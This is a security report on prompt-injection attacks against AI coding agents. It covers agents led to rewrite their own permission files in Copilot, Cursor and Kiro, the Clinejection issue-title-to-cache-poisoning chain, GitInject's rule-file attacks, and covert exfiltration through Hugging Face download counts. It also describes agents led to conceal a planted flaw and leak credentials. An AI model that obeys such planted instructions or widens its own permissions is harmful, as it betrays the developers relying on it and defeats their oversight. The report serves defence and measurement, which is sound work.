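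A harness could instead load only the version that a person has reviewed and committed to Git. That would have excluded NVIDIA's untracked file from the standing instructions. The agent might still open the file, but the text would arrive as a tool result, with less authority. Backslash Security recommends auditing instruction files as carefully as a Makefile, a script that controls how a program is built, and this arrangement would help enforce that audit. The check has to run outside the developer's account, though, because a malicious package running under that account could change the developer's settings.

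## Agents that changed their own permissions, and isolation as a remedy

A coding agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's account, so it may be able to change the settings that restrict it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found this flaw in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) code editor with a built-in agent. All three asked the developer before running an unfamiliar command, but not before letting the agent write to a file that could make commands run without approval.

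### One flaw in three products

| | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) | Cursor (CVE-2025-54135) | Kiro (CVE-2026-10591) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Instructions in a source file or other material the agent reads | An outsider's message, such as a Slack post, that the agent reads through an MCP server | Instructions in a README, code comment or web page |
| File the agent wrote | The project's editor settings, `.vscode/settings.json` | A new MCP configuration, `.cursor/mcp.json` | The editor's task list, `.vscode/tasks.json` |
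| What the attacker gained | Auto-approval of the agent's commands | A command that ran when Cursor started the new server | A command that ran when the developer next opened the project |
| Affected versions | Visual Studio 2022 17.14 before 17.14.12 | Before 1.3.9 | Before 0.11 |
| Fix | Microsoft's August 2025 update | Version 1.3.9 | Version 0.11, which asks before the agent writes to such files |

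The Copilot flaw is the most literal case of an agent changing its own permissions. The attacker's text led the agent to switch on auto-approval, and the harness then ran the agent's commands without confirmation. The official record lists versions of Visual Studio, but the published demonstration used Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a separate Microsoft editor.

Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited an existing MCP configuration file, but not before it created one. A project without this file was therefore easier to attack than one that had it. The file includes the command that starts each server, so once the agent had created it, the attacker didn't need a tool description to persuade the model of anything else.

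Kiro's agent could get a command run without changing its own permissions, because the editor ran it. Kiro shares its foundation with VS Code, which can run tasks from a project file when the developer opens the folder. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) report in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that Kiro's agent could write this file without approval. The editor asks once whether the developer trusts a folder, but it did not ask again when the task file later changed.

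AWS's advisory, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), offers no workaround, so users have to upgrade. The advisory and the entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, both attribute the flaw to insufficient restrictions on the file-writing tool, and neither mentions a language model. This classification is sensible because a vendor can fix a missing restriction.

The full record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It lists the attack as requiring user interaction, whereas Kalendarov and colleagues call it "zero-click". The developer has to give the agent a task and later reopen the project, but never has to approve anything harmful. On 2 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw.

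### Three rounds of repairs to Kiro

AWS had fixed similar flaws in Kiro before. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, a post on a security research blog, reports that on the day Kiro launched in July 2025, its agent could edit the list of commands that run without approval. An attacker could plant instructions in a source file comment, and the developer only had to ask about the code to trigger them. The agent could also add an MCP server, whose command ran as soon as the agent saved the configuration file. AWS fixed both problems within three weeks, in version 0.1.42.

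In February 2026, nine days after Kalendarov and colleagues reported the task file, another team told AWS that Kiro could write to an MCP configuration file in the user's home directory. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how hidden text on a web page led Kiro to add a server, which then ran the attacker's code. The 2025 demonstration had used a configuration file in the project folder, which may be why the earlier repair missed the home directory, but neither account establishes this.

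Embrace The Red had advised AWS to move sensitive settings from the project to the user's profile, and to stop the agent from writing files without approval. Moving the settings would prevent a downloaded project from supplying its own permissions. However, Fishbein's result shows that this helps little if the agent can also write to the user's profile.

Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking the developer to approve the changed configuration, but it loaded the new configuration regardless of the answer. The only approval that had any effect was for fetching the web page, which was a normal part of the task.

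The attack worked within one or two attempts, but the developer in the demonstration had asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which makes the attacker's job easier. Fishbein argues that a request to summarise documentation would be enough, which may be true.

AWS deployed a fix by April, and Fishbein confirmed it in version 0.11.130. AWS did not assign CVE numbers to this flaw or the 2025 ones, so a security team that relies on the CVE catalogue to decide when to update would have missed two of Kiro's three fixes.

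### When permission to edit becomes permission to run

A file edit can lead to code execution if another program later acts on the file without asking for approval. The agent may never request a shell command, so an approval check on shell commands can miss this.

| What the agent edits | What acts on the edit | When |
|---|---|---|
| The list of commands that need no approval | The harness | At the agent's next command |
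| An MCP configuration | The harness | When it reloads the file, sometimes immediately |
| An editor's task file | The editor | When the developer next opens the folder |
| Source code or a test | The developer, the agent or a CI job | When any of them next runs the program or its tests |

Vendors can restrict changes to settings, MCP configurations and task files, because an agent rarely needs to change them. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, which AWS updated in August 2026, Kiro now asks the developer before its agent writes to protected locations, including the `.vscode` and `.git` folders and any file named `mcp.json`. If the developer refuses, the agent skips the edit and continues the task.

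A vendor can't protect source code in the same way, since writing it is the agent's job. Liu and colleagues' attacks used the project's source code. Kiro's list also omits AGENTS.md, the file that NVIDIA's library created.

A list of protected files can miss one that nobody thought of as configuration. Kalendarov and colleagues reported that Cursor's command-line tool for Windows could write a program into the project folder and later run it in place of a standard developer tool. Cursor closed the report, saying that findings requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector". That is a poor answer to this report, because the agent had written the program there with its own file-writing tool. The researchers still listed the command-line tool as vulnerable in June 2026.

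The timing of a review also matters. In Kiro's Supervised mode, the agent writes ordinary changes to disk, and the developer accepts or rejects them at the end of the agent's turn. That could be early enough to catch a task that runs the next time the project opens. It would be too late for an MCP configuration that takes effect as soon as it is saved, so Supervised mode still needs the separate check before the agent writes to a protected file.

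### Approval and approval fatigue

Kiro's default mode, Autopilot, applies ordinary file changes immediately. In both modes, Kiro asks before running a command unless the command matches the developer's list of trusted ones. Kiro checks only how the command begins and does not analyse what it does. A developer who trusts every command that begins with a package manager's name therefore also trusts any project scripts the package manager runs, and the agent may be able to edit those scripts.

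Asking for approval of every action would close some of these gaps, but it leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because nearly all of the many prompts they answer are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer answers 200 prompts a day and one in 5,000 is malicious. On average, a malicious prompt would appear once every 25 working days, among thousands of harmless ones that look much like it. The developer could answer every prompt in good faith for a month and still be badly prepared to catch it.

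There is little direct evidence on approval fatigue in coding. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) expect most developers to give in eventually and choose "allow all", but they don't measure how many do. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cites research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement, including a review from medical informatics. This research makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how often developers approve harmful commands.

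Some products let a model answer most permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and refers sensitive ones to a person. Codex's auto-review evaluates requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" report showed that an attacker could get both products, in these modes, to run a malicious program while checking an untrusted library for security problems.

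The institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to give untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. It also discourages using more restrictive modes when fatigue or time pressure would make human approval meaningless. The advice is defensible for a power grid operator, but following it would prevent most software teams from asking an agent to read a public bug report.

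Kiro has since moved towards more explicit permissions. According to its version 1.0 documentation, Kiro prompts the user before the agent writes files, runs commands or calls MCP tools, and the user can save the answer. Saved answers reduce the number of prompts, but they are also permissions, so the agent must not be able to edit them.

Another option is to let someone other than the developer set the rules. Kiro has a preview feature that lets an administrator write one policy in the AWS console for every developer in a group. The policy can allow a command, file access or MCP call, deny it, or require the agent to ask first. An agent on a developer's laptop can't rewrite the central policy unless it has access to an administrator's account. However, the software on the laptop still has to enforce the policy correctly.

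### What Terok keeps out of the agent's reach

Terok is an open-source environment for running coding agents, built by researchers at a German research centre. It gives the agent a separate workspace and limits what can pass in and out, instead of asking the developer to approve each command. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that step-by-step approval removes most of the benefit of having an agent. They also consider lists of banned commands insecure, because agents find other ways to do the same thing. Instructions to the model are not a reliable substitute, and the strict policy in *CARI* also blocked much legitimate work.

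Their design treats the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

| Question | Terok's arrangement |
|---|---|
| What can the agent read? | Files in its own container, including a copy of the project |
| What can it write? | Anything in the container, and commits to a local gateway repository |
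| What can it reach? | Network destinations that the developer has allowed for the task |
| Where do credentials live? | In a vault on the host machine, outside the container |
| Who can change the boundary? | The developer, from outside the container |

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Terok starts a new one for each task using Podman, which can run containers without administrator rights. The agent can install packages or change configurations inside the container without affecting the developer's files.

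Vyskočil and colleagues first thought the container would be enough, but soon found other problems. An agent in a container can still send out any secrets it can read if the network is open, and it can damage the team's repository if it has the login key. The key for the agent's own model service is also a target, and the agent can't work without that service.

The credential vault deals with this by keeping the real keys outside the container. When software in the container contacts a service, a proxy outside the container inserts the key into the request, so the agent can use the key without being able to read it. Goel's experiment with a cleaned environment gives some support to this approach.

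The git gateway is a local repository between the agent and the team's repository. The agent can commit and create branches there freely. The developer then reviews the combined result and decides what to forward, which takes less attention than approving every command.

The firewall blocks outbound connections by default, though a task can start with a prepared list of allowed destinations. When the agent tries to connect to any other destination, a desktop notification lets the developer allow or deny it. An agent that consults many websites could still produce a tiresome number of these prompts, but they come from software outside the agent's control.

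Terok also runs the whole agent program inside the container, which is an advantage over a sandbox that covers only shell commands. Kalendarov and colleagues found that when a developer opened a project folder in the Codex desktop app for Windows, the app could run a malicious program from that folder outside its sandbox. OpenAI closed the report as not applicable, reasoning that an attacker who could replace the program must already have access to the system. The researchers replied that the malicious file could arrive with an ordinary download of the project. A similar flaw in a program inside Terok would affect the container rather than the developer's machine.

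### The Kiro attack inside a container

Vyskočil and colleagues do not list Kiro among the agent programs that are ready to use with Terok. But suppose a developer ran a vulnerable version of Kiro in a container with the same protections, and the project's README contained the attacker's instructions.

The isolation would not stop the agent from reading the README or writing the task file. When Kiro next opened the project inside the container, the attacker's command would run. The command could damage the working copy and read the project's source code, but it could not reach the login keys in the developer's home directory. The firewall would block a connection to the attacker's server unless the developer had allowed that destination.

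The danger returns if the agent commits the task file and the developer accepts it. If another developer then opens the project in an editor outside the container, in a folder they had already trusted, the task could run with that developer's full permissions. Kalendarov and colleagues warn that a single successful injection could reach several victims this way through a shared project.

Even reviewing the change could be risky if the reviewer downloads the branch into a trusted folder and reopens it in the editor. It would be safer to read the diff before opening the files in an editor that can run tasks. Kiro's fix would help earlier by asking the developer before the agent wrote the task file. The container complements this fix by limiting the damage if the developer approves the write by mistake.

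### What isolation leaves open

Harmful source code is harder to spot than an unexpected task file. The git gateway ensures that a person can review the agent's work, but not that they will review it well. Vyskočil and colleagues concede that this review is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is hiding something, as one did in NVIDIA's demonstration. After a merge, the code may also run in CI jobs that have their own secrets, which Terok's vault does not protect.

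An agent can also misuse the services it is allowed to access. The vault prevents it from copying a key, but the proxy still adds that key to the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent could run up a large bill with the model provider. An allow-list has a similar weakness, because it controls which services the agent contacts but not what it sends them. If a permitted site hosts public accounts, the agent could send data to one that belongs to the attacker. Narrower credentials and spending limits would reduce the harm, but the developer has to set them up for each service.

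Users still have to trust the model provider, which receives the code and data that the agent sends and could return malicious commands. Terok supports models that an institution runs on its own computers, which makes the institution less dependent on an outside company but gives it more work.

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software might let malicious code escape. Vyskočil and colleagues exclude such escapes from their threat model. Terok offers small virtual machines as a stronger alternative, but that option is still experimental.

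The AI Now Institute cites two 2026 vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox as evidence that sandboxes are not completely reliable. That justifies keeping sandboxes updated and not storing valuable credentials nearby, but it is a weak argument against using them. An attack is harder when it requires a sandbox flaw as well as a successful injection, and the institute's demonstration did not include a sandbox escape.

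Terok is working software, but Vyskočil and colleagues report no tests of it against attacks. They explain which safeguard should address each risk, but do not measure how often an attack gets through or how much legitimate work the restrictions interrupt. Shah and Kathrotia measured both for CompGuard. A fair test of Terok would run known attacks inside it and count how many reached the host, sent data out or ended up in code that a reviewer accepted.

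## A GitHub issue title that led to a compromised package

Isolating an agent on a developer's laptop does not protect the secrets in a project's CI jobs. On 17 February 2026, somebody used an exposed publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, one of the coding agents that Xie and colleagues had tested. For seven weeks that winter, Cline's repository had run an AI agent that read every issue the public opened, and an attacker could have reached the token through that agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of the case, which is known as Clinejection. *Clinejection* gives the account of Adnan Khan, who discovered the weakness and published under the name adnanthekhan.

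### From an issue title to the release job

On 21 December 2025, Cline configured GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, to start Claude whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to triage the issue by sorting it and writing a first reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, and it could run shell commands.

The job copied the issue's title into the prompt, so an attacker's text would be in c_1 alongside the job's own instructions. Khan's test title looked like a tool error and contained a request for the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository but led to code that an outsider could control. Installing the package ran a script, so the model had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. 0DIN's demonstration also relied on the agent running code that the model had not inspected.

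At first this gained an attacker very little. The job could read the repository, which was public anyway, and write to issues. The only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models, and GitHub discarded the machine after each run. But an attacker could get beyond this job through the build cache, where CI jobs keep downloaded libraries to avoid fetching them every time. Jobs on a repository's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even a job that doesn't use caching.

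GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry. But since November 2025, it has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as the cache exceeds 10 GB, rather than once a day. An attacker who controlled the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store replacements under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly release job would restore its libraries from the cache and run the attacker's code. That job held the tokens for publishing Cline to npm and to two stores for editor extensions.

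Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and its production job did not read the cache. Neither precaution helped, because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The extension stores tied each token to a publisher instead of to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and production versions belonged to the same package.

### Thirty-nine days, and then the wrong token

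Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried three more times over the next five weeks, received only a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but the page did not show the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed it on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

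The new version differed from 2.2.3 only in its version number and an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. Nobody has established how many developers were affected, but the number is probably below 4,000 because automated builds and mirrors also download packages.

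Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. His assessment is fair, but no safeguard kept the harm low. An installation script can run any command the user can, and whoever wrote this one chose something harmless. Cline later audited every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised ones.

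### What the attacker is known to have done

| Step | What researchers demonstrated | What is known of the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title to shell command | Khan reproduced it in a copy of the repository with his own model key, and every attempt worked | Neither Cline nor Khan identifies a malicious issue |
| Shell command to poisoned cache | Khan had used the technique in other disclosures and reports no test on Cline | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests cache poisoning |
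| Poisoned cache to publishing token | Khan inferred it from the release job's settings | Somebody held a working token |
| Token to altered package | Khan inferred it from npm's rules for tokens | An unknown person published version 2.3.0 |

The failed nightly jobs showed a telltale sign of Cacheract, a tool that Khan had released to demonstrate cache poisoning. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* likewise notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done at each step.

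A security vendor's article, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, claims more confidently that an unknown actor found Khan's proof of concept on his test repository and used it against Cline. That may be right, but neither first-hand account confirms it. The sequence from issue title to compromised package is therefore a well-supported reconstruction, with direct evidence for the last step and suggestive evidence for the cache step.

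### Why CI changes the risk

An attacker can start a triage agent immediately by opening an issue, whereas an attack on a developer's laptop has to wait until the developer imports a rule file or asks about a particular bug. Auto-approval is also only a convenience on a laptop, but an unattended job can't work without it. CI jobs also tend to exist to do privileged work, such as publishing a package or commenting in the project's name, so they hold the credentials for it. Rizwan concludes that letting a model with shell access process untrusted input in CI amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell.

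CI has the advantage of usually running on disposable machines, much like Terok's containers. In Cline's case, the triage job could not change the source code, and GitHub discarded its machine. But the cache remained, and a job with far more authority read from it.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Cline's configuration was unusually open, so it is a poor guide to how other projects would fare. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on workflows (the files that define GitHub Actions jobs) that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. These products are widely used; a GitHub search in September 2026 for Anthropic's action alone found about 30,300 workflow files that mention it.

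For each run, the researchers' software created a fresh repository, opened a pull request or issue containing the attack, and let GitHub run the real job. It then checked through GitHub's interface whether the attack had worked, for example whether a credential had appeared in a comment. No simple check could detect attacks whose success depended on the agent overlooking a flaw, so a language model judged the agent's review in those cases and the researchers inspected every verdict.

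Of 14 attack routes that worked live, the best of three simulated benchmarks missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, because their simulated machines lacked the credentials that GitHub leaves on real ones. Simulation can also raise false alarms. In one test, an error message in a build log led Claude to move a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs when the pull request came from the repository owner's account. When it came from an outsider's fork (a copy of the repository under another account), GitHub never started the job.

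The eleven attacks produced 23 pairings of attack and workflow, and 15 of them worked on at least one model. With any one model, an attack worked in all five runs or in none. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that five runs is a small number. Five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and five failures are compatible with a rate as high as 43%.

The most important factor was where the attacker's text arrived. An attacker can put it in an issue or a pull request's description, which the model reads as part of the task. The attacker can also add a rule file such as CLAUDE.md to the pull request. The job downloads this file with the rest of the proposed change, and the harness loads it as the project's own instructions before the review starts, so the author of the change can instruct the model that reviews it.

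| Model | Attacks that worked from a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked from a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

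Across the models, attacks succeeded in 4 of 30 cases from pull requests and issues and 14 of 18 from rule files. The same instruction to reveal a project's Gemini key failed in every run from a pull request description and succeeded in every run from GEMINI.md, so wording does not explain the difference. Rule files also worked in all five runs when the researchers moved two of the Claude attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face. The newest Claude and GPT models resisted, but the newest Gemini model did not, so waiting for a better model is an unreliable defence.

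An attacker can also exploit a reviewer without stealing a credential. In one attack, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a rule file saying that another team reviewed that type of code. Claude did not report the flaw, although it had done so when the rule file was absent. This attack needs no shell command, so a command filter would not stop it.

The results depend on which GitHub trigger starts the workflow. By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from jobs started by a fork's pull request. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that supplies those secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Gemini key could therefore be stolen this way only from projects that made the same change. The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the default trigger, and the paper doesn't make clear how those jobs would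 get the model keys they need to review an outsider's pull request.

*GitInject*'s results also appear to conflict with Clinejection. Both of its attacks through issues failed on Anthropic's triage workflow with all three Claude models. That workflow was much like Cline's, open to every GitHub user and with no restriction on tools, yet Khan's title worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is most likely due to what the attacks requested. *GitInject*'s attacks tried to make the agent post a token or list private repositories, while Khan's title told it to install a package, which coding agents do routinely. The choice of model may also have mattered, since *GitInject* did not test Opus 4.5. A maintainer who had run only the *GitInject* attacks might have judged Cline's triage job safe.

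### Which settings helped

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how well changes to the workflow stopped the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and how many of five ordinary reviews the agent could still complete.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
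| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four of the above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first change stops GitHub's standard download step from saving the job's access token in a file the agent can read. The change takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to make it. It does not protect other secrets, such as the model provider's key.

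Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack in the set because all of them came from outsiders. But this restriction removes much of the reason for an open-source project to have an automatic reviewer. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Removing Markdown files also rejects legitimate documentation changes, and it may miss the other configuration formats that vendors keep adding.

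Two attacks still worked after three easy changes were combined. One persuaded the reviewer through the pull request's description. The other only cost money, about $1.11 per pull request if the agent complied and $0.32 if it refused. For most projects, that expense is a nuisance and much less serious than a stolen token.

### "Comment and Control"

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published attacks on three products that run in GitHub Actions: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. ThreatCluster's copy of his post, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains that the name is a play on "command and control". Malware conventionally contacts a command-and-control server for instructions, but these attacks used GitHub itself as the channel.

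SecurityWeek reports that a pull request title led Claude's reviewer to run commands and publish the credentials it found, either as a security finding or in the job's log. Issue comments, including one that imitated a section of trusted content, led Gemini's agent to reveal a full API key.

Copilot was harder to attack because, according to ThreatCluster, GitHub had added three protections outside the model: it filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned output for secrets and put the agent behind a firewall. Guan said he bypassed all three. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub for the agent to do its job, so data could still leave that way.

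According to VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, all three vendors paid bounties, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. A team that follows the CVE catalogue would not have heard about the problem, as with two of Kiro's three fixes.

### The vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running with default settings in the vendors' own repositories, so the vendors could not blame careless customers. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the shared weakness as a trust handoff, in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part uses it with more authority than the first part had allowed for.

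| Product | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The command checker treated a Git option as harmless text, but Git treated it as a program to run. Later attacks used reading tools that needed no approval | Anthropic issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI | Google had removed secrets from the agent's commands, but a command could read them from the process that started it | Google scored the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed how the product decides what to trust in unattended runs |
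| Codex | One stage could write AGENTS.md, and a second stage with more privileges loaded it as instructions | OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted |

*GitInject* recovered the Gemini key the same way, which gives Meged's finding some independent support. Meged found each new Claude Code flaw after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

The final vulnerability, CVE-2026-54316, shows how an allow-list can fail. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could access huggingface.co, a site that hosts AI models, without asking permission. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that this covered every page on the site, including repositories an attacker controlled, and applied even when the workflow restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face counts downloads of each file, so a misled agent could encode a secret in its choice of files to download,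 and the attacker could read it from the counts without the agent uploading anything.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists its severity as 6.0 out of 10 (medium). That seems low for CI, where an outsider can start the agent without anyone's help, although the attacker first needed a successful injection.

OpenAI's fix for Codex works only if the separate jobs share nothing an attacker can write to. Cline's triage and release jobs were already separate, but they shared a cache.

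Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of these flaws. Underhill adds that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. The press accounts of the talk show that the attacks were possible but don't give success rates.

### A control for each link in the Cline sequence

| Link | Control that would have broken it | Cline's response |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Run it only for trusted authors or after a maintainer's approval | Removed the agent |
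| An issue title could become a shell command | Give a triage agent no shell and no power to write files | Will limit any future automation to reading |
| The triage job could change what the release job ran | Keep the shared cache out of jobs that hold publishing secrets | Done |
| A nightly token could publish production releases | Publish nightly versions as separate packages, under a separate identity | Not mentioned in its post-mortem |
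| A warning went unanswered for 39 days | Monitor the security inbox and set deadlines for replies | In progress |
| The exposed token survived the clean-up | Test that the old token no longer works | Done |
| A stolen token was enough to publish | Accept releases only from a named CI workflow | Done for npm |

Removing the shell would have given the most protection for the least effort. An agent can sort issues by reading them and calling a few GitHub functions. Without a shell or write access, it could not have reached the cache, however persuasive the title was. CVE-2026-54316 shows that a read-only agent can still leak what it reads, but the only secret in Cline's triage job was a key for Anthropic's models, and the harm from leaking it would have been unauthorized charges.

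The last control in the table is trusted publishing. The CI workflow proves its identity to npm with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. Each release also carries an attestation, a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced it. Plate advises maintainers to disable publishing with ordinary tokens, because a stolen token would otherwise still work. Plate also advises users to be suspicious if a package's attestations suddenly disappear.

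Trusted publishing would have prevented the release on 17 February if npm had also stopped accepting the old token. It would not have stopped an attacker who used the poisoned cache to run code inside the release job, because that job has permission to publish. The altered package could then have been published with a valid attestation. A project that adopts trusted publishing still has to prevent its release jobs from using the cache.

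## How often attacks on coding agents appear on GitHub

For seven weeks, Cline's triage agent read every issue the public opened, and neither Cline nor Khan has identified a malicious one among them. But one case can't show how often attackers plant text for coding agents to find. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a November 2026 census by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, covers about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, plus the README files of two million projects. They found 43 attacks in the issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million items, and attacks in four READMEs.

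Microsoft (2026) reports earlier injection attempts in public repositories with AI workflows, including one that GitHub's web page did not display. Such reports alone don't give an attack rate, because nobody knows how much harmless text appeared alongside the attempts.

### How the census found hidden text

The census searches for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. In issues, pull requests and comments, it searches for HTML comments, which are in the raw text but don't appear on the displayed page. A maintainer who opens an issue with a hidden comment sees an ordinary bug report, while an agent that receives the raw text also gets the comment.

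Nakibly and Babo had first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After some automatic filtering, they had 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms. The largest group of false alarms, 53, was ordinary English that happened to match, and some others were security discussions that quoted attacks. Google had the same problem when it searched the open web, where most simple matches were harmless text such as research papers and security articles.

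The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They took data for earlier months, and all the comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The archive is now very incomplete. In August 2026, it held only about 2% of the issues the researchers had collected themselves.

| Stage | Items remaining |
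|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from known tool markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from a project template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The detector makes no model calls. At its reported speed, it could scan the whole collection on a laptop in about nine hours. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, then screened the hidden text with instructions to flag anything doubtful. The stronger GPT-5.6 Terra rechecked whatever Luna had flagged and sorted it by purpose.

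The template check removed 60% of what was left. Many projects have a template that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and these templates often contain guidance in HTML comments. One hidden note to AI agents in a popular template could therefore look like hundreds of notes from different contributors. The researchers compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025.

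Finally, reviewers read every remaining item on GitHub, along with the project's code where it mattered. They counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. They excluded owners who were testing their own agents. For a project's messages to its own agents, they also wanted evidence that an AI model or its supporting software read the messages. They dropped 502 markers because they could not find anything that read them.

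### Thirty-two attacks out of 1,019

Manual review mattered most for attacks. Of the 5,251 items that reached the reviewers, the second model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of these (3%). Another 830 were not findings of any kind, and 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembles an attack. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had given a milder label, which brought the total to 43.

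When real attacks are this rare, a model that watches for injections will raise far more false alarms than true ones, even if its error rate is small. A project that monitors only its own repository could probably do better, because it knows its own templates and markers, information the model in the census did not have.

The reviewers could not recover attacks that the models had already discarded, and Nakibly and Babo did not measure how many attacks were lost this way. This is somewhat concerning because Luna was later found to be the only model that obeyed some of the attacks. Nakibly and Babo had told Luna to treat the hidden text strictly as data, which should reduce the risk but does not eliminate it.

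The reviewers also used some judgement in deciding what counted as an attack. They excluded 11 items as declared tests, but their 43 attacks include six that sent data to services security researchers often use to prove that a test worked. Dropping the six would leave 37 attacks and adding the 11 would make 54, but attacks are rare in either case.

### Projects that leave notes for their own agents

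Most of the hidden text was not hostile:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | 178 |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | 156 |
| Restrict, identify or trap agents | 345 (15%) | 96 |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | 32 |

The steering is often mundane. About one in nine of those findings is a request for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. Most of the restrictions bar agents from editing a part of the pull request that a person should fill in.

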